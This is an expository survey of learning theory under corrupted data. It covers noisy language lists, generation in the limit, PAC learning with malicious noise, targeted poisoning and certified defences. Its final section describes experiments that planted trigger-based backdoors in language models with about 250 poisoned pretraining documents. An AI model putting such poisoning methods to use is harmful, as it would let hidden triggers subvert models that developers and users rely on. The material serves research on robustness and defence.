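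Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, trace the usual model of contaminated lists to papers by Schäfer in 1985 and by Fulk and Jain in 1989, among others. In this model, the opponent may insert any finite number of false strings but must still list every true one. Related work also lets the opponent leave strings out, which can make two languages impossible to tell apart. For example, the list 3, 4, 5 and so on could be "all but 1" with 2 left out, or "all but 2" with 1 left out. In 1994, Jain allowed infinitely many errors, measured by how densely they occur in the list. Mukouchi and Sato, in 2003, instead limited the kind of error, requiring every corrupted string to be within a fixed distance of a true one, as a misspelling is.

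The form of the evidence can matter more than whether it is clean. Li and colleagues study a learner that reads pairs of strings, exactly one of which belongs to the target, without being told which. On clean data, this learner can identify fewer collections than one that reads true strings. But if the target is every number except 8, every correct pair contains 8, so the learner can find the missing number by counting how many pairs omit each number. After enough pairs, 8 has the lowest count. This works with any finite number of corrupted pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are, whereas a single false string in an ordinary list makes the task impossible.

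### Producing new strings instead of naming the language

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed an easier task, with language models in mind. After each listed string, the learner outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the list. They proved that this task, called generation in the limit, is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages.

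The task is easier because the learner doesn't have to choose between candidates that share enough strings. If the target is either "all but 1" or "all but 2" and the list contains every number, the learner can never tell which is the target, but it can safely output any new number above 2.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe a general method due to Charikar and Pabbaraju. After n strings, the learner takes the first n languages in the collection and discards any that lack a listed string. It intersects the rest in order for as long as the intersection stays infinite, then outputs a new string from the result. Suppose the target is language 5. The learner discards any of languages 1 to 4 that lacks a string of the target once that string appears, so eventually those that remain all contain the whole target. The intersection up to language 5 is then the target. Intersecting it with later languages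 can only shrink it, so every output from then on is correct.

On a contaminated list, this learner can fail as the Halving Algorithm did, because it discards the target at the first false string. Mehrotra and colleagues give an example in which the target is the set of positive numbers. Every other language contains −1 and −2, the positive numbers up to some limit, and all numbers from −100 downwards. The opponent lists −2 and −1, which are false, and then 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner discards the target at −2. At each later step, some other language with a high enough limit still fits the list, and the learner outputs numbers from −100 downwards forever.

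### Finitely many false strings

Other methods avoid this. Raman and Raman proved that generation in the limit remains possible for every countable collection when the list contains any finite number of false strings. One argument is that the second half of the list eventually contains no errors. If the last false string is number 500, the second half is clean once the list reaches 1,000 strings, and a learner whose method tolerates missing strings can work from that half alone.

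Mehrotra and colleagues found a simpler proof that also covers finitely many omissions. They add to the collection every language that differs from one of the original languages by finitely many strings. The enlarged collection is still countable, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner still works on it. A list of the target with finitely many errors is a clean and complete list of one of the languages in the enlarged collection, so the learner eventually generates from that language. It can only output strings that haven't yet appeared in the list, so once all the false strings have appeared, it can no longer output them, and its outputs eventually all belong to the target.

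This is the patch argument without the count of bits. The modified languages correspond to the patched sources in the universal mixture, but they don't help with identification, because a learner that knew the modified language exactly would still not know which original language it came from.

### False strings that never stop

If the opponent never stops inserting false strings, the list is no longer a clean list of any language that differs from the target by a finite patch. There are uncountably many infinite patches, so adding every patched language would make the collection uncountable. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that generation is still possible for every countable collection if the share of false strings among the first n tends to zero. The opponent may also omit any number of true strings, as long as infinitely many remain.

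Their learner never discards a language. It gives language i a tolerance of 2^(−(i+1)), which is the largest share of the listed strings that the language may lack. The tolerance is 25% for language 1 and about 0.05% for language 10. For each language, the learner finds the step since which the share of missing strings has stayed within the tolerance, then adds i to that step number. It ranks the languages by this total, lowest first. A language that exceeds its tolerance moves down the ranking, but it can move up again later. The learner then intersects the languages in order of rank, again continuing for as long as the intersection stays infinite.

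Since the false share tends to zero, the target eventually stays within its tolerance, and its total stops changing. After that, only a fixed, finite group of languages ranks ahead of it. Each language in the group is missing at most its tolerated share of the list, and all the tolerances add up to at most one half. At least half of the listed strings therefore belong to the target and to every language in the group. The intersection of these languages is infinite, so the learner includes the target among the languages it intersects, and its outputs are correct.

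How soon this happens depends heavily on the tolerances. Suppose the false strings come at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the target is language 20. Its tolerance is about one in 2 million, and the false share doesn't fall below that until about 55 million strings have appeared. But the proof works for any positive tolerances that add up to less than 1. If language i has tolerance 1/(2i(i+1)) instead, the tolerance for language 20 is one in 840, and the false share stays within that limit after about 12,000 strings.

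A constant share of false examples can defeat every learner, even on a finite collection. In a variant of an example from Mehrotra and colleagues, there are 100 languages, each containing the numbers 1 to 100 and all larger numbers except those with one particular remainder on division by 100. The opponent lists 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each language, at most 1% of any initial part of this list is false. Only the numbers 1 to 100 belong to all the languages, so once the opponent has listed those, every new output is wrong for one of the languages. Since there are only 100 languages, infinitely many outputs are wrong for at least one of them, and the opponent can have chosen that one as the target.

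The example does not work with fewer languages. Adding the shares as before shows that if the false share is at most c and the collection has fewer than 1/c members, the languages that fit the list have infinitely many of the listed strings in common. The next section explains the more favorable results for a learner that reads a finite dataset with a constant share of bad examples and only has to be approximately right.

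### Covering a share of the language

A learner can generate in the limit and still produce very little of the language. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a generator for English that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. To measure how much of the language a learner produces, Kleinberg and Wei proposed density, the share of the target's strings, taken in a standard order, that the learner ever outputs. If the target is all positive whole numbers and the learner outputs 4, 8, 12 and so on, the density is one quarter. On clean lists, Kleinberg and Wei achieved a long-run density of at least one eighth for every countable collection of languages.

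Mehrotra and colleagues show that this figure still holds when the list contains finitely many errors, because a finite change to a language does not affect densities. It can fail when there are infinitely many errors, however sparse they are. Suppose the target is either the set of all numbers or the set of square numbers. The opponent lists the squares in order, except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it lists the next number that is not a square. This is a complete and error-free list of all the numbers. It is also a complete list of the squares in which the share of errors tends to zero, with only 20 errors in the first million entries. Because the target might be the squares, the learner must eventually output only squares. But only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares, and their share tends to zero as the range grows, so if the target is all the numbers, the learner's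 output has density zero.

The demand is harder to meet if it applies to everything the learner is ready to output at a given step, as it might for one version of a language model that many people use. In the same two-language example, an opponent can then make the learner fail if the list may contain any finite number of errors. The opponent lists numbers in order until the learner is ready to output a good share of all the numbers, then lists only squares. The finitely many non-squares listed so far could all be errors, so the learner has to restrict its output to the squares. The opponent then resumes the full list, waits for the learner to expand its output again, and repeats the cycle forever. The finished list contains every number and no errors, yet the learner keeps returning to a set of density zero. The opponent succeeds because the learner knows only that the number of errors is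 finite. If the learner knew there were at most 50 errors, it could rule out the squares at the fifty-first non-square.

The learner can regain density if the examples arrive in a roughly easy-first order. Mehrotra and colleagues take the standard order of a language to run from easy strings to hard ones. They require that, for some fixed factor b and from some point on, any true string at step n of the list be among the first b·n strings of the target. The opponent can still shuffle the list, but it can't keep jumping far ahead. In the example, the nth square is n², which exceeds b·n once n is greater than b, so a learner that knows b can tell that the squares are not an easy-first list of all the numbers.

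If this condition holds and the share of errors vanishes, their learner achieves a density arbitrarily close to 1/(2b) for every countable collection. The factor b appears because a set containing nearly all of the first n listed strings must contain nearly n of the first b·n strings in the target. The factor 2 allows for strings that the opponent lists before the learner can output them. With b = 2, the guaranteed density is nearly one quarter, and for some collections no learner can guarantee more than one half.

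Mehrotra and colleagues connect the condition with curriculum learning, the practice of training language models on easier material first. Their theorem only partly supports that practice, because an easy-first order does not solve the other problems. In the 100-language example, the opponent already lists the numbers in their natural order. The opponent who prevents identification may list a skipped number very late but never lists any number more than one place early, and the condition allows this for any b above 1.

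### Deadlines

So far, the learner is guaranteed only to be right eventually. Uniform generation, the strictest version of the task, requires the learner to always be right after a certain number of strings, and this deadline is the same for every target in the collection. Non-uniform generation allows a different deadline for each target, but the deadline cannot depend on the order of the list. Generation in the limit allows the deadline to depend on both the target and the order.

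*Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) uses an example that separates the three. The strings are the cells of an infinite grid, and each language consists of one or more whole columns. On a clean list, the column containing the first string must belong to the target, so the learner can output more cells from it. The deadline is therefore one string for every target.

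If one string may be false, the learner needs two strings from the same column to be sure of that column. An opponent can list strings from any number of columns, one from each, and any one of those strings may be the false one, so no single deadline works for every language. If the target has m columns, then among any m + 2 strings at least m + 1 are true, so two of those share a column. Each target with finitely many columns therefore has its own deadline. If a language has infinitely many columns, the opponent can postpone a repeat as long as it likes, and Li and Zhang prove that no learner can meet even separate deadlines for the languages in the full collection. Generation in the limit remains possible because a complete list must eventually repeat a column.

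| Type of generation | What the deadline may depend on | Targets with finitely many columns, one false string | Any set of columns, one false string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | Impossible | Impossible |
| Non-uniform | The target | m + 2 strings | Impossible |
| In the limit | The target and the order | Possible | Possible |

One false string therefore reduces what a learner can generate by a deadline. Li and Zhang also prove that if some learner can meet a deadline, uniform or not, with one false string, then some learner can do so with any fixed finite number of them, although the deadline may be later.

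Their proof for uniform generation uses traps. A trap is a set of listed strings for which the languages that still fit have only finitely many strings in common, so the learner eventually runs out of safe outputs. A deadline exists exactly when there is a limit on how large traps can be. Suppose there is a trap of k² strings when up to i of them may be false, where i is at least 2. Divide it into k groups of k strings. A language that fits the trap lacks at most i of its strings, so it lacks at most i − 1 in every group except possibly one. If one of the groups is itself a trap when up to i − 1 of its strings may be false, we have a trap of k strings. Otherwise, for each group, the languages that fit it with up to i − 1 false strings have infinitely many strings in common. Choose one of these common strings for each group, all of them different. Every language that fits the original trap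 contains all but at most one of the k chosen strings, so these strings form a trap even when only one of them may be false.

Large traps for i false strings therefore imply fairly large traps for i − 1, and so on down to one. The argument also gives a loose upper bound on how fast the deadline can grow. If the largest trap has 10 strings when one string may be false, it has at most 120 when two may be false, and at most 14,640 when three may be.

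Learners do much better when the collection of languages is finite. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that k false strings add at most k times the number of languages to an upper bound on the examples needed. Each language that still fits lacks at most k of the listed strings, so after setting aside at most k strings per language, the rest belong to all of those languages. For three languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a machine with at most two internal states, the bound is 256 strings with no false strings and 286 with ten.

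Without deadlines, every additional false string can matter. For each number i, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, construct a collection of languages that a learner can generate in the limit when up to i strings are false but not when i + 1 are. They use the numbers 0 to i as markers and include two kinds of language. Upward languages contain all the markers and every integer from some point upwards. Downward languages contain every negative integer and none of the markers. Both kinds may contain any other integers. The learner outputs new negative integers until it has seen all the markers, then switches to new large positive integers. With only i false strings, an opponent who has chosen a downward language can't fake all i + 1 markers.

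With one more, the opponent can, and it then defeats any learner. It lists the markers and continues upwards. Since the target may be an upward language, the learner must at some point output a larger number that is not yet on the list. The opponent permanently leaves that number out, lists −1, and continues with still larger numbers. The list still looks like that of an upward language, so the learner must eventually output another unlisted larger number, which the opponent also leaves out before listing −2. The opponent repeats this forever, so the list contains every negative integer, the target is a downward language, and the learner is wrong infinitely often.

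The two results are consistent. Raman and Raman proved that if a learner can meet a separate deadline for each target on clean lists, generation in the limit remains possible with any finite number of false strings. The collections that Bai and colleagues constructed must therefore lack such deadlines even without noise. They must also be uncountable, because finite noise does not prevent generation in the limit for countable collections. The hierarchy therefore does not arise for a learner whose hypotheses are all computer programs, but one false string can still make a uniform deadline impossible, as the targets with finitely many columns show.

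### Lists that contain the learner's own outputs

Much of the text used to train language models now comes from earlier models. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study a learner in a similar position. At each step, the opponent may list either a true string or anything the learner has output before, including its mistakes. The list may therefore contain infinitely many false strings, all of them from the learner's own earlier output.

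Racca and colleagues prove that a learner with a uniform deadline needs no more strings when an opponent can feed its outputs back to it. If the learner needs d different true strings, it can repeat strings from the list until it has read d different ones. Until then, the opponent has nothing new to feed back, so all d strings are true. After that, the learner's outputs are correct, so replaying them does no harm.

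When each target has its own deadline, the learner doesn't know when it is safe to begin. There is a countable collection for which replay makes such deadlines impossible, although finite noise never does this to a countable collection. Without deadlines, generation remains possible under replay for every countable collection but not for every uncountable one. Replay is difficult because the opponent can hold back a true string until the learner has output it. When the string then appears in the list, it may be a replay and is no longer evidence about the target, so the learner has to choose its outputs carefully.

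| Task | Finite collections | Countable collections | All collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform generation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Non-uniform generation | No effect | Some become impossible | Some become impossible |
| Generation in the limit | No effect | No effect | Some become impossible |
| Naming a language inside the target | Some become impossible | Some become impossible | Some become impossible |

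In the last row of the table, the learner outputs a whole language at each step, and these languages must eventually lie inside the target. The opponent may list any string from any language the learner has already output. Racca and colleagues compare this to releasing successive versions of a model that anyone can use to generate text. One early mistake gives the opponent an infinite supply of false strings, and even some finite collections of languages that a learner can handle on clean lists become impossible to handle.

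## Datasets with a fixed share of corrupted examples

In the 100-language example, a false share of 1% was enough to defeat every learner, because the learner had to stop making mistakes altogether. Many practical learners have a more modest aim. They read a finite dataset of examples, each an input with a label, and output a rule for labelling new inputs that should rarely be wrong. Leslie Valiant introduced this model in 1984, and it goes by the name of probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. A year later he added an opponent who controls a fixed share η of the examples. (In the section on approximate predictors, η stood for a gap in log loss. Here it is always the opponent's share. Calculations without a named author are again new.)

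In Valiant's version, called malicious noise, the opponent gets control of each example at random, with probability η. The opponent can then replace that example with any input and any label, knowing the correct rule and everything the learner has done so far. The learner is tested on new inputs from the clean source and scored against their true labels.

### Two rules that look alike

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that such an opponent can keep the learner's error from falling below a certain level. Their proof uses four inputs and separate sources of positive and negative examples. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the proof with a single disputed input, which makes it easier to follow.

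Take two rules that agree on everything except one input, v. Rule A gives v the label 1 and rule B gives it the label 0. Suppose v makes up a share s of clean cases. If A is correct, the clean source supplies v with the label 1 at a rate of (1 − η)s, and the opponent uses all its examples to write v with the label 0, at a rate of η. If B is correct, the opponent writes v with the label 1 instead. The two rates are equal when

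s = η/(1 − η).

The dataset then has the same distribution whichever rule is correct, so more data cannot help. With 5% corruption, a dataset of 1,000 examples contains v about 50 times with the label 1 and about 50 times with the label 0. Any fixed rule the learner outputs has to give v one label, and for one of the two targets that label will be wrong every time v comes up. The error rate for that target is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%.

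The last step assumes that the learner outputs a fixed rule. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for rules that toss coins, but this floor does not hold for such rules. A learner that labels v at random is wrong on only half the occurrences of v, whichever target is correct, so its error is 2.6%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that a learner can always get close to half the original floor, ½ · η/(1 − η), with a reasonable amount of data. Earlier work had proved that no learner can do better, but the learner in that work either needed more examples than there are possible inputs or reached only 6/7 of the original floor.

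Blanc's learner does not know which examples are clean, but the clean examples form a large part of the dataset that some rule in its class fits perfectly. The learner therefore looks for a randomised rule that does well on every such part. In the two-rule case, one part leaves out every v labelled 0 and another leaves out every v labelled 1, and an even coin toss is the best compromise between them. Blanc compares randomised rules to weather forecasts that give probabilities. A predictor scored by log loss would also give each label of v a probability of ½. The gain does not always require coin tosses, because a randomised rule can be converted into a fixed one with about the same error if no single input is common.

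A stronger opponent sees the whole clean dataset and chooses which examples to replace, so it can remove inconvenient examples as well as add false ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares this "nasty" noise with malicious noise. If v makes up 10% of the cases, the opponent can relabel half the occurrences of v, and a fixed rule may then be wrong on all 10%.

| What 5% corruption means | Lowest error, fixed rule | Lowest error, randomised rule |
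|---|---|---|
| Chance picks the examples, the opponent rewrites them | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| The opponent picks and rewrites them | 10% | 7.5% |
| The same, but the learner knows how often each input occurs | 10% | 5% |
| The opponent picks them but changes only the labels | 10% | 5% |
| Chance flips the labels | 0 | 0 |

(Limits for unlimited data, from Blanc's formulas except for the last row.)

### Random label noise

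The last row describes the model in Angluin and Laird (1988), *Learning From Noisy Examples*. The inputs are genuine, and each label is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. The opponent above could use every false example on v, but random flips at a rate of 5% change only two or three of the roughly 53 labels for v in 1,000 examples, so the true label keeps a large majority. As long as the rate is below one half, the correct label is the more likely one for every input. Angluin and Laird show that a learner who knows only that the rate is below one half can estimate it from the data.

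Noise of this kind makes the learner need more data. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible pattern of labels. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* states that for a target error e and a noise rate ε = ½ − Δ, on the order of d/(eΔ²) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. This is the same 1/(1 − 2ε)² growth as for a universal predictor naming clean symbols. By this formula, a 5% noise rate requires about 23% more examples than no noise, and a 40% rate 25 times as many.

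Computing time can be a separate obstacle. Angluin and Laird show that their strategy's search for a suitable rule is intractable in general, although they give a fast method for one important class of logical formulas. For malicious noise, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes Kearns and Li's general method for turning any fast learner that needs s clean examples into a fast learner that tolerates a corrupted share of roughly log(s)/s. At that rate, a batch of s examples is entirely clean about once in s tries, so a learner can train on many batches and keep the rule that fits fresh data best. For s = 1,000, the tolerated share is about 0.7%.

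Both kinds of noise do much more damage if the learner sees only positive examples, like the language learners of the previous section. Suppose each input has 101 yes-or-no features, and the correct rule is "feature j must be on" for some unknown j. In 90% of clean positive examples every feature is on, and in the other 10% exactly one feature other than j is off. Each of the 100 possible inputs with one feature off makes up 0.1% of the examples. If the opponent inserts the missing input, the one with feature j off, at about the same rate, the learner can't tell which feature is j. Kearns and Li use this construction to prove that a learner of such conjunctions can't tolerate even 0.1% corruption if its error must be below 10% on both positive and negative cases.

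### Poisoning aimed at one case

An opponent may want to cause an error on one particular case rather than raise the average error. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data and wants the bank to make one particular decision wrongly. In the paper's model, the opponent sees the clean dataset and the test case, then replaces up to a share η of the examples. The learner is not told which case is the target. Its error is the probability that a randomly drawn test case can be attacked successfully.

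In the realisable case, where some rule in the class is right about every clean example, the lowest possible error is of order dη. To see why it can be this high, suppose that 20 inputs have unrelated labels, that each makes up just under 0.1% of the examples, and that an opponent can corrupt η = 0.1% of them. If the opponent must corrupt the data in the same way for every test case, it can erase all the examples of only one input. But if it knows the test case, it can erase the examples of whichever of the 20 inputs is being tested, and the learner has to guess. This affects about 2% of test cases.

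Their learner achieves an error of the same order by majority vote. It divides the n examples into about 7ηn parts and trains a separate rule on each. The opponent can corrupt at most about a seventh of the parts, so the majority is wrong only if more than a third of the rules would have been wrong without corruption. Each part contains about 1/(7η) examples, enough for an error of order dη, so the majority is wrong on a share of test cases that is also of order dη. The learner makes no random choices.

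In the agnostic case, no rule needs to be perfect, and the learner's *excess* error is its error beyond that of the best rule in the class. The best possible result is much worse than when some rule is perfect. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that only randomised learners can achieve it.

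Hanneke and colleagues start with a coin-toss example. The learner sees a record of 10,000 tosses and has to predict one more. The opponent knows the outcome of that toss and may change 100 of the 10,000, so η is 1%. If the coin is fair, no learner can be right more than half the time, even with a clean record. If the learner predicts whichever side has the majority, it is wrong about 98% of the time, because the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000 and the opponent can nearly always push the majority to the wrong side. They proved that there is a distribution on which the opponent can similarly force every deterministic learner to have at least twice the error of the best rule.

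A learner can protect itself by drawing about 1/η tosses at random and calling their majority. When η is 1% and the learner draws 101 tosses, the opponent has altered only about one of them, which matters only if the vote is nearly tied. If the opponent turns 100 heads into tails, the record has 49% heads on average, and the learner is wrong about 58% of the time instead of 50%. This increase of 8 percentage points is close to √η, which is 10%. Using so few tosses also adds error on clean data, because the learner sometimes misjudges a slightly biased coin, but this added error is also at most on the order of √η.

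No learner can improve on the square root. If a learner does well without an opponent, its probability of predicting heads after clean tosses of a coin with bias p must rise from near 0 to near 1 as p goes from ½ − √η to ½ + √η. That range contains about 1/√η steps of width 2η, so the probability rises by the order of √η on at least one of them. The opponent picks a coin whose bias is in the middle of that step. If the next toss is heads, the opponent makes the record look as if it came from a coin at the lower end of the step. If the next toss is tails, the opponent makes it look as if it came from a coin at the upper end.

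With d coins, each coin has about 1/d of the record, so an opponent who knows which coin matters controls a share dη of that coin's tosses. This gives √(dη). The opponent draws the biases at random so that the learner can infer nothing about the target from the other coins.

| Opponent's share η, with d = 10 | Realisable case, dη | Agnostic case, √(dη) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
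| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

(Orders of magnitude only, without constants or logarithms.)

The difference arises because conflicting clean labels can leave the evidence about a test case almost balanced, so that a few changes reverse the prediction. When a rule fits the clean data perfectly, the opponent has to erase or outnumber that evidence. The constants also matter in practice, because the explicit upper bound that Chornomaz and colleagues prove, 36√(ηd) · log(e/(ηd)), is below 100% only if ηd is less than about four in a million.

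The randomised learner remains safe even if the opponent sees its random choices before altering the data. Chornomaz and colleagues have the learner draw one number r between 0 and 1 and answer 1 if r is below the probability that the original learner would have answered 1. If the opponent can lower that probability from 0.50 to 0.42, the answer changes only when r lies between 0.42 and 0.50. The opponent must still choose the coin before the learner draws r. If r were fixed forever, the learner would be deterministic and the opponent could choose a coin based on r.

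### Corrupted expert advice

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies the same question for a learner that makes decisions one after another. At each step, the learner divides its trust among N experts, and then every expert has a loss between 0 and 1. The true losses come from a fixed distribution under which the best expert's average loss is at least Δ lower than any other's. An opponent may change the losses that the learner sees, and C is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change to any expert's loss. Regret is the learner's expected true loss minus that of the best expert.

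Their learner belongs to the same family as the weighted majority algorithm. It multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−r · loss) after each step, for some rate r. If it knows the gap, it can set r = Δ/2, and its expected regret is at most

4 ln N/Δ + 4C,

however long it runs. With 1,000 experts, a gap of 0.1 and C = 500, this comes to about 2,280.

The proof starts from a standard bound. On the losses the learner sees, its regret is at most (ln N)/r plus r times a sum of squared differences between the experts' losses and the best expert's. A squared difference is at most 1, and any expert other than the best has a true gap of at least Δ, so this sum is at most the true regret R divided by Δ. Changing from observed to true losses adds at most 2C. Therefore

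R ≤ (ln N)/r + 2C + (r/Δ)R.

Setting r = Δ/2 makes the last term R/2, and solving for R gives the bound. None of these steps requires the observed losses to follow any distribution, so corruption only adds a term.

No learner can improve on the term C by more than a constant factor. Suppose one expert is always right and another is always wrong, and the opponent shows a loss of zero for both during the first C steps. The learner can't tell them apart and loses about C/2. These losses occur during the corruption, whereas the universal predictor's small figure for recovery counted only the losses afterwards. Like the weighted majority learner after a stretch of junk, this learner may also keep following a rival for a while. If the rival's loss is 0.1 higher per step, a false lead of 500 lasts about 5,000 steps and can add another 500 to the regret.

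Amir and colleagues show that a learner that knows neither Δ nor C can achieve a regret of the same order with a learning rate that falls like 1/√t, provided it applies the current rate to all past losses. A common variant applies to each loss the rate from when that loss arrived, so early losses permanently count for more than later ones. The two methods perform similarly on clean data, but when the corruption comes first, the variant can have a regret of order C/Δ instead of C.

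Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, found a weaker dependence on C by counting regret on the corrupted losses. The lowest possible regret is then of order

ln N/Δ + √(C ln N/Δ).

In the example above, the square root is about 190, compared with 500 for C. Ito notes that which of the two scores to use depends on what the opponent corrupts. If the experts' own predictions are corrupted, the learner actually incurs the corrupted losses. If only the learner's observations are corrupted, the learner is scored on the true losses, and the C in Amir and colleagues' bound remains. The same choice arose for a forecaster with a faulty thermometer, who could be scored against either the reading or the actual temperature.

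Corruption is harder to handle when the learner sees only the result of its own choice. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) reports that the first bounds for such learners multiplied C by a term that depends on the running time, and that an added term of order C has since become the standard benchmark. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that a seller who sets prices for T rounds without knowing C has no method that keeps regret to the order of C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T. In its example, only prices above ½ can reveal that the data are corrupted, but each of them loses ½ on clean data, so a seller that has to do well on clean data can test very few of them.

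### Voting over separately trained parts

Hanneke and colleagues' voting method refines a practical defence from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which divides a dataset into parts, trains a neural network on each, and answers with the label that gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so inserting or deleting an example changes only one part and at most one vote.

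Suppose 250 networks vote on a picture, 180 for "cat" and 70 for "dog". Each inserted example can turn at most one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 110 by two. After any 54 insertions, "cat" still wins by at least 126 to 124. A fifty-fifth could produce a tie, and the tie-breaking rule might favour "dog". If the opponent alters existing examples instead, the guarantee holds for only 27 alterations, because an altered example may leave one part and enter another, changing two votes.

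This guarantee applies to one answer and does not imply that the answer is correct. Accuracy also falls, because each network trains on so little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. With 250 parts, each network trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time by itself.

| Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions tolerated | Accuracy with trusted images | Label flips tolerated |
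|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

(The accuracies are for clean training data. The numbers tolerated are those at which half the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer.)

A vote of 180 to 70 is therefore much more decisive than usual on this dataset. Splitting the data into more parts raises the largest possible guarantee, but it makes the networks worse and their votes more divided. On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn from few examples, 1,200 parts gave 95.9% accuracy and tolerated 448 insertions or deletions among 60,000 images, which is still only 0.7% of the dataset. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) increased the share of test images with a guarantee by up to 3.9 percentage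 points on CIFAR-10, without further loss of accuracy.

### Tempered updating

A Bayesian learner can also limit the effect of corrupted examples by giving all its data less weight. Tempered updating raises the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gave to the data, to a power between 0 and 1 before reweighting the hypothesis. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) derives a form of this rule by conditioning on partial information about the data instead of every detail. If the power is α/(α + n) for n observations, the data never count for more than α observations, however large n becomes.

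If an opponent replaces 1% of a million fair coin tosses with heads, the share of heads rises to 50.5%. An ordinary Bayesian who starts with equal weight on every bias estimates 50.5% with a standard error of 0.05 points, and so practically rules out a fair coin. Tempering with α = 1,000 gives the same estimate but a standard error of 1.6 points, so a fair coin remains entirely plausible. Tempering keeps the learner from becoming certain of a false value, but it doesn't remove the error the opponent introduced, and it leaves the learner just as uncertain when the million tosses are clean.

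The randomised learner of Chornomaz and colleagues, which handles general classes of rules, is also a tempered learner, and their proof bounds how much accuracy it may lose. It picks a rule with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the rule's error rate on the dataset. For m rules they set t = √(ln m/η), which does not grow with the amount of data. With 1,000 rules and η = 0.1%, t is about 83, and changing 0.1% of the examples changes each rule's probability by a factor of at most 1.18. The learner's average error on the dataset may be up to (ln m)/t, or 8.3 percentage points, above that of the best rule, even if no examples are corrupted. A smaller t would make the learner more stable but less accurate.

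### A small trusted dataset

The other defences treat all examples as equally suspect. If some examples are known to be clean, the learner can do better without giving up accuracy on clean data. In the two-rule argument with 5% corruption, v makes up 5.3% of clean cases, so the probability that 100 trusted examples include it at least once is above 99%. One trusted label for v is enough to decide between the rules, which removes the floor.

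This works so well because all the corruption affects one common input. An opponent who knows about the trusted examples could instead divide the same 5.3% among 1,000 rare inputs with unrelated labels. A hundred trusted examples would then settle the labels of only about five of these inputs, and the learner would need about 19,000 to see each input once on average. The learner could also ignore the suspect data and use only m trusted examples, but its error would be of order d/m.

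Trusted inputs can help even without labels. Blanc shows that they reduce the lowest error under nasty noise from 1.5η to η, because the opponent can no longer mislead the learner about how often each input occurs. The learner needs somewhat more of these inputs than labelled examples. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, trusting the images but not the labels raised the accuracy with 250 parts from 55.7% to 90.3%. Each network could then learn general features from all 50,000 images and needed its own part only for the labels. The two figures come from different training methods, so trust alone may not account for the whole difference. The guarantee that relies on trusted images also does not cover an opponent who can insert images.

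## Poisoned data in trained neural networks

The theorems about datasets measure corruption as a share of the examples, whereas the trigger calculation gave a number of examples that does not grow with the dataset. The difference matters for language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web. An opponent can put a few hundred pages online but can hardly supply 0.1% of everything. Experiments now show which of the two measures fits real networks better. (Calculations without a named author are again new.)

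### A nearly constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger string. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

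They measured success by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, when they added the trigger to a prompt. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models, trained on the usual amount of data, and 0.00016% for the largest.

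The number of inserted documents needed stayed between 100 and 250 while the amount of text varied by a factor of 43. If a fixed share of the text were needed, the number would have grown by the same factor. Partition voting would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 separately trained models, to guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents.

Model size is a possible confounder. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones trained on more text. Larger models also learn more from each example, and the two effects could cancel. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the results were similar.

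A wider test used Pythia, a family of open models with public intermediate versions. The researchers took versions of one model from about 25%, 50% and 99% of the way through training and taught each to switch from English to German after a trigger. At the same learning rate, all three learned this within about four poisoned batches.

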